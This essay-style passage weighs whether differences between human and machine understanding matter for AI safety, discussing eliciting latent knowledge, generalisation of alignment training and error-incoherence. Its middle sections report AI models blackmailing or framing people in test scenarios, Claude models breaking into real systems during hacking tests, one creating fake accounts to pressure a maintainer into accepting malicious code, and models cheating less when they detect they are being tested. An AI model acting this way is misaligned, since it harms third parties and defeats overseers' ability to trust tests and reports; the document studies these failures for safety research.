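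6. Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint. GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was a rare piece of text, even if the task was otherwise the same, which suggests a lasting effect of learning to predict text.

Her example for the second principle shows how long this can take. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. They then reached for the helper, which seemed to show they preferred kindness. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only when it got help. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about half the time. The original team objected to details of the new experiment, but in 2024 a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks research on AI has too little of this back-and-forth. It is harder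 in AI because the field moves so fast that a model may be out of date before anyone repeats the experiment, but researchers can reuse the tests on its successors.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

Controls are also necessary when a machine fails. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone asks when a machine's strange mistake reflects a deep difference in ability and when it reflects only a superficial one. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises his rules for a fair comparison: give machines the limits humans have, give humans the limits machines have, and adapt the task to each.

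In the ConceptARC puzzles, people saw coloured grids, while the models did best with the grids written as digits. To test both under the same conditions, researchers could give people the digits or give the models only pictures. Alternatively, they could give each group the format that suits it and compare the rules that people and models find.

A fair comparison also requires testing people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A critic makes this mistake by assuming, without testing anyone, that people who understand a concept never misapply it.

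### Five steps applied to one claim

Chen and colleagues offer five steps for judging claims about understanding. Suppose a critic says, "Transformers can't understand a changing situation, because they can't keep track of it." We can test this claim with evidence from the five cups.

The first step is to specify the system. "Transformers" might mean the architecture in general, one trained model, or a model that can write notes or run programs. The theorem about answering at once applies to the architecture with a fixed number of layers and no written steps. But most people who hear the claim will think of a chatbot, which can write such steps.

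*Step 2: specify the target.* The target has to be the arrangement of objects after a list of known moves, because the evidence covers only that. "A changing situation" is too broad, since it could also mean a family quarrel, in which people's feelings and intentions change as well as their positions.

*Step 3: choose an account of understanding.* The critic's reason is that transformers can't do something, which suggests an ability-based account, on which a system understands the moves if it can work out where the cups end up for lists of any reasonable length. The critic could also require that the system has handled real cups or has conscious experience. But then its ability to track the cups would no longer determine whether it understands, and the critic would need a different argument.

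*Step 4 is to check the evidence against the claim.* The theorem supports a limit on very long lists for a system that must answer at once, but it doesn't rule out a 32-layer network succeeding on 50 moves. The small transformers trained by He and colleagues solved lists of up to 128 moves when they wrote down each arrangement, which contradicts the claim in its general form. This success is evidence of a wider ability, though it doesn't prove that they would succeed on a million moves. On a model-based account, even a perfect score would be indirect evidence. Researchers would also have to look for the arrangement in the network's activations and change it, as they did with the Othello board.

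*Step 5: state the conclusion.* The original claim is false on the chosen account, but a narrower one survives. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't reliably follow arbitrarily long lists of such moves unless it writes down intermediate steps. This narrower claim rests on a standard conjecture and on experiments that agree with it, and it doesn't cover family quarrels.

The same steps can narrow a claim that a machine does understand something. Chen and colleagues mention that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. This result is about one trained model and one set of exam questions, so it doesn't establish that AI understands the law. On an ability-based account, the score is some evidence that GPT-4 could apply legal rules to short, clearly described cases. It would take a separate test to find out whether GPT-4 could advise a client who leaves out the most important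 fact.

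## Whether a difference in understanding matters for safety

A client who follows bad advice from GPT-4 can lose a lawsuit whether or not GPT-4 understands the law. Some people conclude that safety depends only on what AI systems can do, not on whether they understand. Others think that a system with concepts unlike ours could be dangerous in ways that tests of its abilities would miss.

### The case that only abilities matter

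In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of a paper on AI safety, one reader compares people living alongside advanced AI to ants living next to a person. The person is more capable than the ants and will have ideas about how things should be, and before long the ants' ideas won't matter. The argument requires only that the AI is more capable than people and prefers some outcomes to others. The AI doesn't need to understand people, just as a gardener can destroy a nest without understanding ants.

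Even in a small incident, an AI's actions can cause the same problems whether or not it understands what it is doing. During a test in 2026, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package reached 15 systems, according to the security company Sophos.

This argument is right about how much harm a system *could* do, but how much it is likely to do also depends on how it tends to use its abilities. A locksmith and a burglar may be equally good with locks. Developers estimate these tendencies by testing a system in some situations and assuming that it will behave the same way in similar ones. That is safe only if the system groups situations as the developers do. Otherwise, it may pass every test and then behave badly in a case that looked just like the others to the developers.

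### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how this could go wrong. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out actions that lead to such videos. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might rig the camera to keep showing a diamond and then let a thief take the real one. People would approve of the predicted video even though the diamond they wanted to protect would be gone.

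The predictor must have some internal record of the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show after the theft. To find out whether the diamond is still there, the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. They train the reporter on cases in which people can be sure what happened, and hope that its answers will also match the predictor's internal record when people can't be sure.

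The resulting reporter could be a "direct translator", which finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
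| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens with a photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first three rows, where the two reporters agree, so developers can't tell from the reporter's training score which one they have. When people mislabel cases, the human simulator even scores higher. If they label 10 out of 1,000 cases wrongly, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels because it makes the same mistakes, while the honest translator matches only 990.

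Christiano and colleagues call one version of this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that someone uses to think about the world. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The predictor might instead record what is at each point in space. Translating between these is easy, because one can look up the diamond's position and check which human category it falls into. Christiano and colleagues worry most about the case where the predictor uses patterns that people wouldn't recognise as concepts, which would make translation much harder.

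If training favours the simpler reporter, a large difference in concepts makes the dishonest one more likely. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary. If the AI's concepts are close to ours, the dictionary is short and the translator is simpler. As the concepts become less alike, the dictionary gets longer but the model of human thinking stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler.

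Christiano and colleagues considered several other remedies and found a way each could fail. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes later proposals that could also fail. One was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. But a human simulator could make its answers unpredictable by using the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

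These worst-case arguments don't show that failure is likely, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails. They count a wrong answer as a failure only if the AI understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong, so the problem isn't simply misunderstanding. Even an AI with exactly our concept of a diamond could end up telling people what they expect to hear.

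### Whether capable systems arrive at our concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the dictionary to be short. It holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, and that most capable learners will find them. A balloon full of gas, for example, contains a vast number of molecules, but the details of their motion average out, so what happens a metre away depends almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. A learner with limited memory should therefore learn these quantities in order to predict the balloon's effects. Wentworth expects something similar for trees, cars and other everyday things. If he is right, an AI that guards a diamond will probably have a concept much like "diamond", because so much of what happens in the vault depends on where the diamond is.

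The hypothesis could be wrong if some things people care about have no such neat summary, or if people and machines use different summaries. Christiano and colleagues themselves thought it possible that language models mostly use human concepts and that researchers just need to find them.

The Othello network is a small real example of a mismatch, because it recorded who owned each disc instead of the disc's colour. Once researchers guessed this, they could translate easily, since a disc's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is. Wentworth's hypothesis also has some support because separately trained networks roughly match in which things they represent as similar, and because grandmasters seemed to learn a few of AlphaZero's concepts.

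The taxi network is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, because it predicted good routes through New York without a coherent street map, the most natural concept for the job. Wentworth could reply that the network saw too little variety, and the version trained on random walks did cope better with detours. But the hypothesis would then predict shared concepts only in systems with enough ability and experience, and nobody can say in advance how much is enough.

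Human values are a harder case than diamonds. An AI that predicts physical events has an obvious need for a concept of an object, but not for one of fairness. A language model, however, needs some idea of what people consider fair to predict what they write about a divorce or a strike. It therefore has a reason to represent the concept, but this doesn't give it a reason to act fairly.

### What alignment training carries over

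Alignment training is post-training that aims to make a model act as its developers intend, even in cases it has no rule for. It can test a model's concepts. A person who understands why blackmail is wrong will usually see why framing someone for a crime is wrong too. If a model groups these actions as people do, teaching it about one kind of wrongdoing should also improve its behaviour in situations involving other kinds.

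Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues ran such tests at Anthropic and reported them in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios. In these, it worked as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave copies of the model different extra training and measured how often each one misbehaved.

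| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

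The last row is the most informative. In the advice conversations, the AI has no tools and faces no temptation; it only helps a person think through a hard choice. Yet training on these conversations changed what the model did when it had to act, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the best training on similar temptations. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

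Training on examples much like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test, but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the original scenarios, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice training worked, which suggests that the model uses some of the same concepts when it gives advice and when it acts. But the researchers found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A person who understands why blackmail is wrong would still understand it if called by a different name. The model seems to have learned partly about right and wrong and partly about how a character called Claude behaves.

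Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In July, two months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies of leading models from several developers. Among other things, the models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

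A model may generalise poorly because it doesn't recognise what a new situation has in common with old ones, or because it does but gives the similarity too little weight. The second explanation fits Sonnet 4 better. Sonnet 4 wrote the advice in the training data when given the relevant parts of the constitution, so it could already produce the reasoning that cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22% of runs to 1%. It needed training to use that reasoning without a reminder.

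### Whether the models knew their targets were real

The same question arises about real harm. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In August it found the fourth in transcripts that this review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

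Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models lacked understanding if they couldn't tell a real company from a simulated one, but if they could tell and carried on anyway, their priorities were wrong.

A simple calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose a model thinks that its target is real with probability p, and that harming a real organisation is k times as bad as completing the test is good. Then it should carry on only if

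1 − p > k × p, or p < 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 100, the model should stop as soon as it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the target is real, so a model with sensible priorities doesn't have to be sure that it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes similar advice from Claude's constitution, which calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

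Sophos describes how the three models in the first incidents differed. Claude Opus 4.7 realised it had reached real systems and kept attacking, which is a failure of priorities. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real. The models faced different situations, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model could recognise a real target and act on that knowledge.

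Mythos 5 is the hardest of the three to classify. Its developer had told it that nothing was real, and tests of this kind try to look realistic, so it had better grounds for doubt than a human intruder would. But by the calculation above, doubt was a reason to stop. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. In motivated reasoning, what someone wants affects what they believe, so bad priorities can produce what looks like a failure to understand.

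A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to blame on ignorance. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Using fake supporters to win someone's trust requires some knowledge of how people decide whom to trust, so the model seems to have understood people well enough to try to manipulate one.

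Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Either the newer models had better training, or they noticed that they were being tested.

An experiment from November suggests that a model's better understanding of its situation can make it look safer in tests than it is elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very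 tentative.

### Trusting systems that don't understand

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who wrote the stochastic parrots paper with colleagues, reject this way of describing the incidents. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), they argue that the hacking incidents were basically security failures, and that talk of "rogue models" makes a product sound powerful while shifting responsibility for what happened from the company to its software. They also thought the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked, but the proofs of October and November have made that judgement out of date.

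People did misconfigure the tests, and Anthropic accepts that its security failed. That failure explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why one model stopped and another kept going. Even if Anthropic is fully responsible for Claude's behaviour, it still needs to find out what causes that behaviour.

Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Bender worries more about AI's immediate risks than about harm to humanity as a whole. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, for which she writes, has criticised Seattle's use of AI to process emergency calls and urged patients not to let their doctors record them. On this view, the main danger is that people see fluent text, imagine a mind behind it, and trust the AI with decisions that require understanding.

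Doctors' trust in an AI tool can affect how many of its errors they miss. Suppose the tool writes 10,000 medical notes and 100 of them contain a serious error. Doctors who read every note carefully and catch 90% of the errors will miss 10. If they trust the tool and catch only 10%, they will miss 90. Trust can also cancel out an improvement in the tool. If a better version makes a tenth as many errors but doctors stop checking, they will miss all 10, as many as the careful doctors missed with the original version.

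The danger of trusting a system too much depends on machines differing from people, but it exists even if Bender is wrong that models only manipulate linguistic form. When a doctor explains correctly how two drugs interact, patients can usually assume that the doctor will remember this when writing a prescription. A model may give the same explanation and then fail to apply it, just as models in the potemkin experiments misapplied concepts they had just defined. Chen and colleagues note that people often discover such limits only after serious failures in places like hospitals and courts. This is probably the most practical reason to care about the difference between human and machine understanding in everyday uses of AI.

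### Erratic and consistent errors

If models lose track of long tasks, as many of them do, that might at least prevent them from carrying out a long and harmful plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for evidence by asking whether models fail in the same way each time. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. For example, suppose several agents should each set a heater to 20°C, and we run each of them many times.

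| What the agent does | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses 23°C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Chooses 17°C half the time and 23°C half the time | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Chooses 20°C half the time and 26°C half the time | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal, like the agent that always chooses 23°C, would have a low share. A model with a high share fails in a different way each time, and Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents.

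The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors were due to variance. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer can't be the whole explanation.

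The effect of size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. They concluded that advanced AI may sometimes cause accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

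The critique's main objection to the paper is that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the errors are. Suppose a model starts with a bias² of 50 and a variance of 50, and a later version has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9. The share due to variance has risen from 50% to 90%, yet the later version is far less erratic. The critic adds that a rock is perfectly consistent by this measure, and that the experiments can't support conclusions about superhuman AI. One of the researchers replied, agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured.

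The researchers acknowledge another gap. Their tests had clear right answers, so what they scored differed little from what they wanted. Suppose instead that developers train the heater agent with a thermometer that reads three degrees too low. As the agent improves, it will heat the room to 23°C more reliably, which reduces its variance but not its bias. The camera in the vault has the same fault, because it rewards the AI for what people can see. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate in such cases, and conclude that mistakes in the training goal deserve more attention.

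Erratic errors aren't necessarily less harmful, either. If an agent does something disastrous in one out of 10,000 tasks, and a company runs a million tasks a day, it will have about 100 disasters a day. Developers can reduce random errors by combining several attempts. For example, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth. But averaging doesn't reduce bias, and an agent can't average actions such as sending an email.

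### Task length as a safety margin

The limit on long tasks does offer some protection. A plan that would take a skilled person a year is beyond an agent that can reliably do only a day's work. How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly the time horizon grows. If the horizon is now H, doubles every d months, and a dangerous task would take a person time T, the horizon reaches that task after

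d × log₂(T / H) months

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours, the reported work week. It compares the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months with METR's first estimate of seven months.

| Length of the dangerous task for a person | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 40 months |
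| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 32 months | 63 months |

At the faster rate, making a task ten times as long adds only about a year of protection. Requiring higher reliability also adds little time. If agents' 80% horizon is a fifth of their 50% horizon, they will reach a given task length at 80% reliability only about eight months after they reach it at 50%. Even if benchmarks exaggerate agents' horizons for real work by a factor of 40, that adds about 19 months, as long as the benchmark and real-work horizons grow at the same rate. OpenAI's internal figures grew more slowly, and at that rate the margin would last longer.

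A horizon also describes what one agent can do alone with a 50% success rate, but an agent may be able to cause harm with a much lower success rate or with help. As in the search for proofs, an agent that rarely succeeds may still succeed by trying many times. This matters most when failures go unnoticed, because an agent that is detected on its first attempt may not get a second. Agents can also divide some kinds of work among themselves, and a person can supply the long-term plan, as Alpöge did for much of the Riemann proof. Monitoring can stop some harmful actions regardless of the task's length, but it works less well if a model's reasoning is hidden or the model behaves differently when it detects the monitoring.

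AI's limited ability to complete long tasks is a useful safeguard against harmful projects that need months of uninterrupted work, but it doesn't protect against harms that happen quickly. Claude broke into real systems within individual test runs, and a wrong decision about an ambulance takes seconds.
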